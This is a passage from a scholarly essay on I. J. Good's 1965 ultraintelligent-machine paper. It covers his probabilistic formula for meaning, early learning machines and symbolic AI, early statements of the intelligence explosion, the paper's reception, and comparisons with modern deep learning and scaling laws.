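| Waiting at the stop | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.115 | −9.0 | −3.6 |
| Tomorrow's dentist | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The news makes the man ten times as likely to think of a taxi as its denial would, but only 1.2 times as likely as silence would, because he already suspected that he had missed the bus. If the probability when nobody tells him anything is an average of the other two, weighted by his belief, he was about 81 per cent sure. A more hopeful man, who gave only a 10 per cent chance to having missed the bus, would think of a taxi with probability 0.057 if told nothing, and the effectiveness would be 7.2 decibans. The meaning would be 10 decibans for both men. Good preferred (7.1) because he thought that how far someone believes a statement "should not be very relevant to its meaning".

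Formula (7.1) is a weight of evidence. If an observer knew that someone had told the man either the statement or its negation, and could somehow see him think of a taxi, the odds in favour of the statement would rise tenfold. Under the formula, the meaning of a negation is minus the meaning of the original statement, so a double negation restores the original meaning.

Prior belief can still affect the value of (7.1) through surprise. A man who was sure he had plenty of time may first think "But it's only ten o'clock!", while a man who expected the news goes straight to the taxi. Their probabilities after hearing the statement then differ, and so do the values of (7.1). Good could attribute the difference to their frames of mind, but that makes a person's beliefs part of G, and we could then compare the statement's meaning for two people only if they believed the same things.

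Good called (7.1) a reasonable first approximation and thought that a formula based on K, his measure of causal tendency, might be better. K gives the taxi a value of log(0.97/0.70), or 1.4 decibans. The choice matters most for rare thoughts. If a statement raises a thought's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, (7.1) gives it 30 decibans, three times its value for the taxi, though the thought will still hardly ever occur. K gives it about 0.004 decibans. This is a good reason to prefer K if a statement's meaning lies in what it causes people to think.

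### Where the formula has trouble

Formula (7.1) can miss what a statement is about. Someone who hears "There's a spider on your shoulder" will probably think of a spider, as will someone who hears "There isn't a spider on your shoulder". If the probabilities of that thought are 0.9 and 0.8, it contributes only 0.5 decibans to the first statement's meaning under (7.1). If its probability without either remark is 0.001, it contributes 29.5 decibans under (7.2). Good could reply that the two sentences differ in what they assert, and that this difference shows up in other thoughts, such as that of brushing the spider off. That seems right, but then (7.1) measures what a statement asserts about its subject, and something else is needed to identify the subject.

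Necessary truths cause a different problem. Finding the meaning of "Seven eights are fifty-six" with the formula requires knowing what a person would think after being told that this is false, with no reason to doubt it. But anyone who knows the multiplication table has an excellent reason to doubt it. Good could apply the formula to people who haven't learned the table, or to mathematical statements whose truth the listener doesn't know. The formula also has an advantage here over defining a statement's meaning as the class of statements equivalent to it. All logical truths are logically equivalent, so that definition gives them all the same meaning, whereas (7.1) can distinguish them by the thoughts they provoke.

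People also understand statements they don't believe. A voter may know exactly what a candidate is promising and think only "He's lying." Good defines the probabilities for a listener who trusts the speaker, so he could say that the promise's meaning for this voter is what she would think if she believed it. Meaning would then be a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks. This answer works for the promise but is hard to apply to "You are fast asleep", which nobody can hear and accept in the ordinary way.

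The formula can also separate different statements with similar effects. "The last bus has gone" and "The drivers are on strike" may both make the man think of a taxi. But (7.1) covers every sequence of earlier thoughts and every frame of mind, and if he had been thinking about wages, the two statements would lead him to different thoughts. The formula may separate statements too readily. "The final bus has gone" will remind somebody of a cup final, so hardly any two wordings will have exactly the same meaning. Good accepted that meaning comes in degrees, and he called two statements close in meaning if they leave similar subassemblies behind or have similar effects.

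Private associations also affect the formula's result. For a man who once proposed to his wife on a night bus, the statement about the last bus may mean something romantic. Good suggested including many people to get a "multisubjective" meaning, and only "literal-minded" people and robots to get the literal one. But anyone choosing the literal-minded people must already know which responses are literal.

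The formula also has no term for the things a statement is about. Two men in different towns could hear that the last bus has gone and have identical thoughts, though only one of the buses has left. Nothing in (7.1) determines which bus each statement is about or whether it is true. Good could answer that he was only looking for the physical embodiment of meaning, and that the statistical dictionary supplies the link to objects. He could add that the assembly for "bus" grew out of encounters with real buses. These replies are reasonable, but they place reference in the history of the assemblies, which is outside the formula.

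### The economy of meaning

Good argued that brains represent meanings because doing so saves space. If each proposition can be stated in 100 ways and a brain stores each wording separately, each association between two propositions requires 100 × 100, or 10,000, associations between wordings. Storing meanings instead saves a factor of 100 on propositions and 10,000 on associations. Good called the figure of 100 a pure guess, but the saving on associations is always the square of the saving on propositions. He thought the saving on associations mattered for long-term recall, because recalling one fact usually requires having several others in mind.

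Good compared storing meanings with storing every wording of them. If someone knows a million propositions with 20 million associations among them, storing every wording takes 100 million statements and 200 billion associations. A brain that stores meanings needs only the 20 million associations, but it still has to get from each wording to its meaning. If it used a separate link for each wording, it would need another 100 million links. The total would still be about 1,700 times smaller than 200 billion, but the brain would have to store all 100 million wordings. To get the full saving, it needs general rules, such as grammar, that convert a new sentence into its meaning.

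People seldom hear a fact in all 100 wordings, so a brain could instead store only the one it heard. Rules would still be useful, because they let a person use the fact when a question comes in different words. Good had noticed that people sometimes remember the meaning of a passage for a long time but seldom its wording. This fits his argument but doesn't show that economy is the reason. He also defines a proposition here as a class of logically equivalent statements, the representation he had earlier found too unwieldy for a machine. He needs the class only for counting, since the brain would store subassemblies.

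### Meaning as the continuations of a text

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris argued that patterns of which sentences occur together could serve as data for a theory of meaning. This idea underlies distributional semantics, which studies the meaning of words and sentences through the contexts in which they appear. Word embeddings apply it to single words. For whole passages, a language model provides something very like Good's probabilities, because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text.

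Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, define the meaning of a text, from the model's point of view, as the scores the model gives to all its possible continuations. The score M(t | u) of a continuation t after a text u is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. To compare two texts u and v, they sample 20 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long, and average

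$$|\log M(t \mid u) - \log M(t \mid v)|$$

over all 40. If v is the negation of u, the expression between the bars is Good's (7.1), with a continuation in place of the next thought and an adjustment for length.

The method agreed fairly well with people's judgments. On seven sets of sentence pairs, its correlation with human ratings of similarity averaged 0.66 using Falcon-7B, compared with 0.76 for a rival system specially trained to compare sentences. The average fell to 0.22 when Liu and colleagues used only the probabilities of the next token, since a word like "The" is a likely continuation of almost anything. A thought carries more information than a token, but the result still favours Good's broader description, which covers all future thoughts, over his formula, which covers only the next one.

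| | Good | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What follows the statement | Thoughts, which can lead to actions | More text |
| Comparison | The statement and its negation | Any two texts |
| Whose meaning | One person's, in one frame of mind | One model's, after training on many writers |
| Listener's trust | Assumed | Not assumed |
| Measurement | None | Calculated from the model's probabilities |

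The row on trust matters because the text that follows a statement often disputes it. The row on measurement shows the modern version's main advantage. Good did not claim that people could find his probabilities by introspection, and no instrument of his day could have measured them.

*A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) also contrasts the distribution of each word's contexts with a "negative context distribution." But leaving a word out doesn't deny anything, so this only loosely resembles Good's use of negation.

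What people say after a statement also depends on their habits of speech. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested a theory that speakers avoid redundancy. After "I have two cats", a speaker would rarely add "I have a cat", because the first sentence entails the second. A low probability that one sentence follows another should therefore indicate entailment. Across several large collections of sentence pairs, language models' probabilities did predict entailment better than chance, but entailed sentences were more likely to follow, not less. Merrill and colleagues suggest that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows, for example when they explain something. The probabilities therefore contain information about meaning, but extracting it requires a theory of how people talk. Good's formula would need a similar theory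 of how people think.

Language models have also revived the question of reference. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models learn patterns in human language about the world, "not patterns in the world itself". The replies listed in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) include Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. This is close to Good's formula, in which a statement's meaning lies in its relations to other thoughts. In a 2022 survey, about half the language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

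Another reply is that models inherit reference from the people whose words they learn. People today can refer to Napoleon because they learned his name through a chain of speakers that goes back to those who knew him. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this but thinks it leaves open how a model's numbers carry the inherited reference. Rhee also describes a stricter test by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, which requires that an internal state carry information about a thing and that a history of selection make carrying that information its function.

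Good's proposed machine could plausibly pass that test. Its assembly for "bus" would respond to buses, and reinforcement would have preserved the connections responsible. Good expected the machine to learn meanings much as a child does, and thought its education would be easier if it were "somewhat of a robot", because a robot's activity is concrete.

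## The paper among machine intelligence research of its time

Good's plan to bring up a neural network rather like a child put him in a minority in the field. In his 1959 report for IBM, he described two ways to build an intelligent machine. One was to imitate the physiology of the brain to some extent. The other, which most researchers had taken, was to analyse an activity that takes intelligence, such as playing chess or proving a theorem, and then get any suitable machine to do it. Good pointed out that imitating intelligence doesn't strictly require understanding it first, since people might copy the structure of a brain without understanding it.

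### The learning machines

The best-known machine of the first kind was Rosenblatt's Perceptron. In the simplest version Good describes, a grid of sensory points connects at random to a set of association units, each of which connects to one of two responses. Some connections excite and others inhibit. A unit with five active excitatory inputs and two active inhibitory ones has an input of 3, and its output is 3 times the unit's current "value". The experimenter trains the machine by making one of the responses send back a signal that raises the values of the units that feed it, so that they count for more next time.

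Good doubted that Rosenblatt's perceptron had achieved much. He had heard that Rosenblatt told a symposium in November 1958 that his new theorems superseded his earlier ones, and that the new ones were wrong as well. Good also could not find out from the publications what the machine had actually done. It seemed able to distinguish shapes in the left half of its field from those in the right, and "there was a rumour" that it could tell squares from circles. Good suggested that after seeing a great many squares, the machine might recognise a new one because it covered nearly the same area as an old one, which would hardly require a concept of a square.

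Good credited Rosenblatt with choosing a good name, which had attracted publicity and a $100,000 grant, with thinking a lot about artificial neurons with inhibition, and with showing that mathematicians ought to work on such networks. Some of Good's account is hearsay, and he wrote it before Rosenblatt had properly reported his experiments. By 1965 he was citing Rosenblatt's 1962 book without complaint.

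The British researcher Albert Uttley had built a small machine from nine photocells joined by leaky condensers, and had trained it to recognise T-shaped shadows. His "conditional probability" machines counted how often signals occurred together. If a bell had rung 20 times and food had followed 18 times, such a machine would give food a probability of 0.9 the next time the bell rang. Good was referring to these machines when he complained that the simplest learning machines used frequencies alone, so they could not make sense of "ferry" and "fare".

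Good was more interested in an idea that Uttley had developed with his colleague Russell. They suggested that the brain might represent the information in an event, −log P, by a time delay. Suppose the bell has a probability of 1/4, and the bell and food together have a probability of 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the delays are 2 units and 3 units. The difference of 1 unit corresponds to a probability of 1/2, which is the probability of food given the bell. A nerve circuit could therefore find a conditional probability by comparing two delays. Good noted that the same method works for mutual information, weight of evidence and his measures of causal tendency. He thought that the brain probably used several representations at once, and warned against applying "Ockham's lobotomy" too readily.

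Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium, a 1958 design for recognising patterns, is even closer to Good's account of recall. Selfridge imagined a crowd of demons reading a letter, some of which look for features such as a crossbar. Each letter of the alphabet has its own demon, which shouts louder the more of that letter's features are present, and a last demon picks the loudest. Good cites Selfridge for the principle of asking "Is there a doctor in the house?", which Good used in his imaginary library of tuned circuits. The library's master control fetches the document with the strongest response, and so does the same job as Selfridge's last demon.

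Arthur Samuel's draughts program at IBM learned while running on an ordinary computer. It scored a position by adding up weighted features, and it adjusted the weights by comparing that score with the one it reached by looking several moves ahead. Good treated this weighted sum as the same kind of formula as a retrieval score with freely chosen weights.

Good thought game-playing programs were worth writing because they shed light on intelligence without being too difficult. But he worried that a chess program might beat a grandmaster with an opening trap stored in its memory, which would be "a hollow victory". So he proposed "randomized chess", in which the pieces on the back rank start in a random order with the bishops on opposite colours. There are 2,880 such orders, or 1,440 if mirror images count as one. Bobby Fischer launched a similar game in 1996, with 960 starting positions because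 he also required the king to stand between the rooks.

Good largely agreed with the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who thought a machine's initial wiring mattered little as long as it had many communicating parts. In 1965 Good supposed that money and complexity could make up for a lack of ingenuity, so that a well-designed machine with a billion components and a carelessly designed one with ten trillion might be equally good. He accepted that some design was necessary, including enough inhibition to keep assemblies from spreading.

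Good argued for random wiring in 1959 on the grounds that a large enough random network "will contain every network that will ever be required". Size alone doesn't guarantee this. If five billion neurons each send a thousand connections to random places, about 330 million rings will form in which one neuron connects to a second, the second to a third and the third back to the first. But there will almost certainly be no trio in which every neuron connects to both of the others, and adding neurons makes such a trio even less likely unless each neuron also gets more connections. Good meant randomness within small regions, where tightly connected groups are far more common, and his argument holds only in that form.

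### The programs Good hardly used

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the most influential programs of the other kind. Their Logic Theorist of 1956 proved theorems in logic by working back from the theorem to intermediate steps, and they followed it with a program meant to solve problems in general. In 1958 John McCarthy proposed a program that would store knowledge as sentences in formal logic. Given that its user was at his desk, that his car was at home, and which distances people can walk and drive, the program would deduce that he could reach the airport by walking to the car and driving.

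None of the 112 references in Good's 1965 paper is to a work by Newell, Simon or McCarthy, though one lists McCarthy as an editor. Good does cite papers by Selfridge and Uttley from a symposium where McCarthy also presented a proposal. The omissions don't show that Good was unaware of symbolic research, because he lists only works that he mentions in the text and refers readers who want a bibliography of artificial intelligence to one that Marvin Minsky published in 1961.

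In 1959 Good wrote that he supported mathematical work on artificial neurons and also favoured attempts to mechanise logic, geometry, chess and the reading of handwriting. He mentioned simulating animals with very few neurons as a further approach, though he was shaken by the thought of "a large steel lobster wandering about Westchester County", where IBM had its laboratory.

Good expected the ultraintelligent machine to combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks. The computer would do the parts of thinking that people had fully analysed, and the networks would do the rest. He thought this division would roughly match the one between the conscious and unconscious mind. People reason consciously when they do logic, but they can recognise a face without being able to draw it, so a programmer can't write down how they recognise it.

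Good preferred networks mainly because of the problem of meaning. A program like McCarthy's needed something close to the canonical language that Good suspected might be impossible, and its designers would have to solve every problem of semantics before the machine could use ordinary language. A network might instead learn what it needed through reinforcement. Good's preference was reasonable, but nobody had yet built a network that could learn more than very simple discriminations, while symbolic programs were already proving theorems.

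Good complained that the literature on machine intelligence sometimes overlooked the difficulty of estimating the probabilities of events that have never happened. He thought this mattered because people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances.

### Earlier statements of the intelligence explosion

In the last-invention passage, Good cites three of his earlier writings. The first is a 1951 review of a book by the British computing pioneer Douglas Hartree. The citation shows that Good thought the review made part of the argument, but it doesn't show how much.

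Turing had already made similar predictions. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of machine intelligence, quotes his view that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Turing imagined the machines improving by learning and by talking to one another. The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch came closer to Good's idea in 1952, when he described John von Neumann's proposal for a machine that could assemble a copy of itself. McCulloch added that since the machine could learn, it could also make other machines better adapted to their surroundings.

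Good's second citation is to his 1959 report, to which Muehlhauser dates the idea of an intelligence explosion. The idea is already clear in that report, although History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the 1965 paper. Good writes in the report that once people have designed a machine that is "good enough, say at a cost of $100,000,000", it can design an even better one, and that at this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". The report came out in June 1959 and is based on a lecture he gave at IBM on 17 December 1958, so he may have made the argument in public six months before it appeared in print.

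In the 1959 version, the first machine only has to be good enough to design a better machine, whatever its other abilities. Good's argument requires only this, but in 1965 he requires the machine to surpass everyone at everything, and deduces from this that it will be better at designing machines. His 1959 cost estimate of $100 million is a thousandth of the sum he later gave for simulating a whole brain, and less than half of what he later thought anyone would spend.

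Good's phrase "critical size" recalls nuclear physics. If each splitting atom in a pile sets off 0.9 others on average, a chain reaction falls to about half a per cent of its original strength after 50 steps. If each sets off 1.1, the reaction grows to 117 times its original strength. An intelligence explosion likewise needs each improvement to bring at least as much further improvement. Turing had already compared minds to atomic piles in 1950. He wrote that most minds respond to an idea with less than one idea on average and a few respond with many, and he asked whether a machine might also respond with many.

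Elsewhere in the 1959 report, Good came close to describing how a machine might do this. He defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to work better. The method of making these changes is itself a procedure, which he called "type II", and a machine that also improves this method is doing type II learning. For example, a student who gets better at studying, as well as at algebra, is doing type II learning. Good noted that there could be further levels, but he didn't connect them with the explosion.

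The third citation is to his 1962 essay on social implications, which takes up seven pages of *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly baked ideas" that he edited with two colleagues. He gave his talk to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in January 1963. In the published proceedings it appears alongside papers on artificial neurons for recognising speech and on threshold logic, the mathematics of units that fire when their weighted inputs are large enough. The talk's title mentions only "an artificial intelligence". By May 1963 Good had a draft called *The Subassembly Theory of Memory and Meaning and its Relevance to the Economical Construction of an Ultra-Intelligent Machine*, but the published title omits the brain theory.

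### Howard Campaigne's conference paper

The title of that draft survives in a bibliography by Howard Campaigne, a mathematician at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. His *Time Is – Time Was – Time Is Past* (1964) surveyed attempts to make computers intelligent. He read the paper to a military electronics conference on 16 September 1964, and the printed version is marked "Unclassified" on every page. Good had been a consultant at a division of the Institute for Defense Analyses that did mathematical research for the NSA, which is probably how Campaigne came to see the draft.

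Campaigne opens with a legend about the medieval friar Roger Bacon, who built a talking head that destroyed itself because nobody understood it. He despairs of getting his colleagues to agree on what would count as an intelligent machine, so he wants to start with machines rather than people and find out what limits them. His model is the history of flight. Inventors spent centuries trying to imitate birds, but the solution came from the propeller and the internal combustion engine, which don't occur in nature. This is an argument against copying the brain, which is the approach in most of Good's draft.

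Campaigne goes through five abilities that Minsky thought any thinking machine must have: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Researchers had demonstrated all of them except induction, by which Campaigne means building a model of the world from a sample. Like Newell and Simon, he stresses the importance of intermediate goals. If a problem has six unknowns with forty possible values each, a blind search has to cover about four billion combinations. If an intermediate goal lets the searcher settle three of the unknowns first, there are only 64,000 combinations to try, then 64,000 more, which cuts the work by a factor of 32,000.

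Campaigne mentions Good in a single sentence, in the passage on learning. He reasons that if learning just means adaptive behaviour and has no limit, a machine that learns would be "the last invention man will ever have to make", and he credits the idea to Good. He leaves out Good's condition that the machine be docile. His argument also differs from Good's, since he relies on unlimited learning and never mentions machines that design better machines. One of his examples, a 1959 program that designed motors, would have suited Good's argument.

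Campaigne gives no source for the remark, but the May 1963 draft is the only work by Good on his list, so Good had probably written some version of the last-invention passage by then. Campaigne used one of Good's conclusions but not the theory named in the draft's title, and he doesn't discuss subassemblies, regeneration or meaning. He does want machines with many parts working in parallel, and remarks that the brain may be "a committee of slow components", but he credits this organisation to Selfridge.

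Campaigne's and Good's reading lists show how far apart the two approaches were. Only Campaigne lists work by Newell (ten entries) and McCarthy (his proposal), and only Good lists work by Hebb and Rosenblatt. Both cite Ashby, Minsky, Samuel, Selfridge and Uttley.

Good argued for building the machine because human survival depended on it, while Campaigne called building it "a matter of self-respect", like climbing Everest or putting a man on the moon.

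### Reception before the mid-1980s

The published paper seems to have made little impression on researchers. No review from the time has been found. An information retrieval textbook from the 1970s cites Good's 1958 report rather than the 1965 paper, which was easy to find in libraries by then. Later accounts of a control on total brain activity start with Braitenberg's 1978 proposal rather than Good's earlier one.

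This evidence is fairly weak, because it comes from a handful of works and a writer can read a paper without citing it. A systematic citation count might turn up readers in psychology or statistics. But the neglect has a plausible explanation. In the years after 1965 the leading American laboratories concentrated on symbolic programs, so a long paper on neural networks and word statistics had few natural readers there.

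In his 1970 article on the social repercussions of computers, Good divided computers into thirteen generations, five of which had yet to arrive, and repeated his argument that an ultraintelligent machine was only a few decades away. Nobody seems to have taken up his suggestion of an association to deal with the dangers.

Good also returned to the subassembly theory of the brain. The *Subject Index of the Good Thinking Bibliography*, which covers his writings, lists "Associative thinking and the subassembly theory" under item 861. The 1965 paper is apparently item 397, because the pages listed for artificial associative memories and attention span match it. Item 861 is also indexed under astrology, so the theory may have been only one of several topics in it.

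The paper's ideas received more attention outside the research literature. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good about the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In the accompanying novel, Arthur C. Clarke explains the origin of the computer HAL by saying that in the 1980s Minsky and Good had shown how to generate neural networks automatically. This fictional history credits Good for neural networks, the part of his work that later readers forgot. In 1979 the British psychologist Christopher Evans used the phrase "ultra-intelligent machine" in *The Mighty Micro*, a popular book about the coming effects of cheap computers.

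## The proposed neural network compared with deep learning

The leading AI systems are now neural networks, and most researchers train them with deep learning. A deep network passes numbers through many layers of artificial neurons, and its developers repeatedly adjust the strengths of the connections to reduce its errors. Large language models, which predict how a text continues, are networks of this kind. Good backed neural networks when most researchers preferred symbolic programs, and he foresaw several features of today's systems, but he expected his network to learn in a very different way.

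### The machine Good had in mind

Good expected computers to send pulses about a million times as fast as the brain does, but the cortex has about five billion neurons working at once. If one fast processor did the work of a million neurons, a machine would need 5,000 such processors to match the cortex. Each neuron also adds up a thousand or more inputs, which raises the number to at least five million. Good concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with very many parts working at the same time. He allowed that it might just manage without this, because the brain has to guard against unreliable neurons and a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

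Five billion neurons with a thousand connections each would need five trillion wires. Good suggested giving many of the artificial neurons a tiny radio transmitter and receiver instead, with a range much shorter than the machine. Two neurons would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency. More accurate tuning would mean a stronger connection, and reinforcement would improve the tuning. He still liked the idea in 1993, when he told Banks that it would save an enormous amount of wiring. By then he had connection strength depend on amplitude.

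It would have been hard to find enough frequencies for the radios. A pulse that lasts a billionth of a second takes up a band about one gigahertz wide. If 1,000 neurons within range of one another each need their own band, they need 1,000 gigahertz in total, far more than ordinary radio circuits can handle. Pulses a thousand times longer would need only one gigahertz in total, but the machine would then be a thousand times as fast as a brain instead of a million. Modern chips avoid the problem because they store connection strengths as numbers in memory and do thousands of multiplications at once, rather than using a separate wire for each connection.

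Good proposed an umbrella-shaped network. A thin disc of artificial cortex would form the canopy. The "spikes" beneath it would fill a cone and presumably connect the disc to the central control that regulates its activity. The machine's senses and limbs would connect to the two surfaces of the disc.

A human would do much of the teaching, so Good wanted inputs and outputs that a teacher could easily understand, such as a field of vision, a sense of touch and artificial limbs. His account of how a child learns to speak suggests what the early lessons might be like. A baby has a built-in tendency to exercise its voice. Good supposed that pleasure centres in its brain reward it for making a sound that matches one it has just heard, while its parents reward new sounds with attention. Assemblies form for single sounds, then for syllables and short words, and the assembly for a word also shares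 parts with those for experiences such as the taste of milk.

The machine would also have a large conventional computer "at its beck and call" and a large but fairly slow information retrieval system. These would cost millions of dollars, but Good thought they would add little to the total cost.

### Scale in place of good design

Good suggested that 10¹³ carelessly designed components might match 10⁹ well-designed ones, which would mean that careful design reduces the number of components needed by a factor of 10,000. He offered the numbers as an example and didn't derive them.

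The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a similar lesson from the history of AI in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that general methods that take advantage of more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on their designers' knowledge of a subject. Researchers can now also estimate the gains from better design. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of 10,000 in about nine years. The true figure could be anywhere from about five to fifteen years, but the estimate makes Good's factor look reasonable.

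Size can't make up for some design differences. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the transformer, the design behind most language models, with an older kind of network. The older networks made little use of text more than about a hundred tokens (words or parts of words) back, while transformers continued to benefit from earlier text. Training matters as well. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion connection strengths, trained on human feedback, to those of a model with 175 billion but no such training.

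Good also left out the amount of experience a network needs. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

L is the model's average error per token, measured as −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. N is the number of connection strengths, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Raising N from 10⁹ to 10¹³ reduces the middle term from 0.35 to 0.015 but leaves the last term unchanged.

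Good's limit of ten million statements in a human lifetime would be about 150 million tokens if each statement had fifteen. With that much text, the formula's last term is 2.1, so even an infinitely large network would do worse than a network of a billion connections trained on a trillion tokens, whose two terms add up to about 0.53. This suggests that for networks of this kind, no amount of extra size can make up for too little training text. However, Hoffmann and colleagues used at least five billion tokens for each model, so this calculation applies their formula well outside the range of their data. Children also learn from much less text than language models do.

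It isn't clear whether Good's "components" are neurons or connections, and the two counts now differ greatly. Figures in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post by a group of researchers on the forum LessWrong, imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. It has 27 billion connection strengths. Its connections exceed Good's lower figure, but its neurons number about a thousandth of that figure. The largest open models, with trillions of connections, approach his higher figure.

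Good warned that without better theory, designers might need too many experiments to be practical. Even if they knew every relevant number for the human cortex, they would need a theory to scale those numbers down to a smaller network. Deep learning researchers have the opposite problem, since they want to try settings on a small network and use them on a large one. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues worked out mathematically how to do this. They tuned a model with 40 million connection strengths and successfully transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion.

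### Meaning, language and tools

Good's most clearly correct prediction was that designers could get by without a detailed knowledge of semantics because "the artificial neural network will largely take care of it". Developers of language models supply no dictionary and no list of equivalent statements, yet the models translate, paraphrase and answer questions. Good set two conditions, that the designers choose the right parameters and that they connect the network properly to its senses and limbs. Language models learned from text alone, without meeting the second condition.

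He also considered language central to the machine's abilities. He wanted it to translate and perhaps to produce "fine prose and poetry at high speed". He thought it very possible that scientific imagination depends more on natural language, or something like it, than on formal logic. Results in competition mathematics offer some support. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard while reasoning in ordinary language.

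Good's attached computer and retrieval system resemble the tools that language models now use. A model can write a short program to do a long calculation, or search a collection of documents for a fact it hasn't learned. Good proposed combining a conventional computer with partly random networks, and many AI systems now work in roughly this way, though their networks are less random.

When Good talked to Banks in 1993, he remembered rating networks only "as likely as programming". He pointed out that brains use both methods, since they have a parallel structure and also use language and reasoning, and that evolution can produce a compromise when one works better. The 1965 paper's bet on a network has held up better than this even-handed view, because AI now relies mainly on networks, which often write the programs too. But his point about compromise was sound. The two methods make up for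 each other's weaknesses when a network finds a proof and a conventional program checks it.

Good also suggested that a machine might do better with a somewhat longer attention span than the human one of about twenty thoughts. He expected a limit to this span for any given cost, because the network would eventually be too small to handle the relationships among very complex concepts. Transformers also need much more computation for a longer memory. In the basic design, the network compares each token with every earlier one, so 20 tokens require 190 comparisons and a million tokens require about 500 billion.

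Turing had proposed some of these ideas in 1950. He suggested building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. One approach he considered was to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and then teach it to understand and speak English. Good's plan follows this approach closely, with a network based on Hebb's theory as the child's brain.

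### Learning from errors

In Good's network, a synapse's strength can randomly go up a step after the synapse helps a neuron fire, and down a step when it is idle. This rule contains no measure of error. Suppose a neuron fires when its inputs add up to at least 0.8, and it receives pulses through synapses with strengths 0.5 and 0.4. The total is 0.9, so it fires. Even if the neuron should have stayed silent, Good's rule gives both synapses a chance to get stronger, which would make the mistake more likely next time. Good wanted the teacher to use positive and negative reinforcement, but he didn't explain how a reward or punishment would reach the right synapses among trillions.

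Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had published a better rule in 1960. Their machine adjusted each connection by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(d-y)\,x_i$$

where x is the input to the connection, y is the neuron's total, d is the total it should have had and η is a small constant. If the total in the example should have been 0.5, the error d − y is −0.4. With η at 0.25, both active connections weaken by 0.1, and the same inputs now give 0.7. One correction has halved the error. Connections that carried no pulse don't change.

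This is an early form of gradient descent, the method behind deep learning. The gradient indicates how much a small change to each connection strength would increase the error, and the machine adjusts all the strengths slightly in the direction that reduces it. The alternative is to change the strengths at random and keep the changes that lead to a reward. With a million connections, a random change typically raises or lowers the error only about a thousandth as much as the best change of the same size would reduce it.

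Rosenblatt's early reinforcement rules, which Good reviewed in 1959, had much the same weakness as Good's own. But in his 1962 book, which Good cites, Rosenblatt describes an error-correction rule that changes the connections only after a wrong answer. If the neuron should have fired, the rule adds the inputs to the strengths, and if it should have stayed silent, the rule subtracts them. Rosenblatt and others proved that this always succeeds after a finite number of mistakes if any set of strengths can separate the two kinds of input. The number of mistakes is at most

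$$\left(\frac{R}{\gamma}\right)^2$$

where R is the length of the longest input, treated as a vector, and γ is the distance from the best dividing boundary to the nearest input. With R at 10 and γ at 0.5, the neuron makes at most 400 mistakes, however many examples it sees.

The Widrow–Hoff rule and Rosenblatt's convergence proof covered only a single layer of adjustable connections. Training a deep network also requires working out how much each connection in an earlier layer contributed to the error. Rosenblatt tried sending corrections backwards through the network, but his neurons either fired or didn't, so a slight change in a connection's strength usually had no effect that could be used to calculate a gradient. Good's neurons and stepped synapses had the same drawback.

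Alexey Ivakhnenko, working in Kyiv, found a way round this in the same year that Good's paper came out. His method builds a network one layer at a time. Each unit takes two inputs, u and v, and fits a formula such as

$$a + bu + cv + du^2 + ev^2 + fuv$$

to the data. Ten inputs make 45 possible pairs, so the first layer has 45 candidate units. The method keeps the ones that predict best on data they weren't fitted to, and their outputs become the inputs to the next layer. In 1971 Ivakhnenko described a network with eight layers. He was building on a type of formula associated with Dennis Gabor, and Good's references include a 1961 paper by Gabor and colleagues about a filter that improved its own settings. Good therefore knew of at least one machine that learned by reducing its error.

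In 1967 the Japanese mathematician Shun'ichi Amari proposed training networks with more than one layer by gradient descent, adjusting the weights after each example. Backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate the gradient for every layer, became popular after a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Amari's work came too late for Good to use, but the learning rules of Widrow and Hoff and of Rosenblatt were already in print. Good included nothing like them, and this is the biggest difference between his machine and a modern network.

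Good's random steps have a modern counterpart in stochastic rounding. To save memory, developers sometimes train networks whose connection strengths can take only a limited number of values. A typical correction is then much smaller than one step between values, and ordinary rounding would round it to zero. Stochastic rounding can preserve its effect by moving the strength a whole step at random. If the correction is 1 per cent of a step, the strength moves 1 per cent of the time, so on average it changes by the right amount. Good wanted small probabilities for a similar reason, to stop the strengths from changing too quickly. In stochastic rounding, though, the gradient determines the direction and probability of each step.

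### The teacher, the brain and the ape

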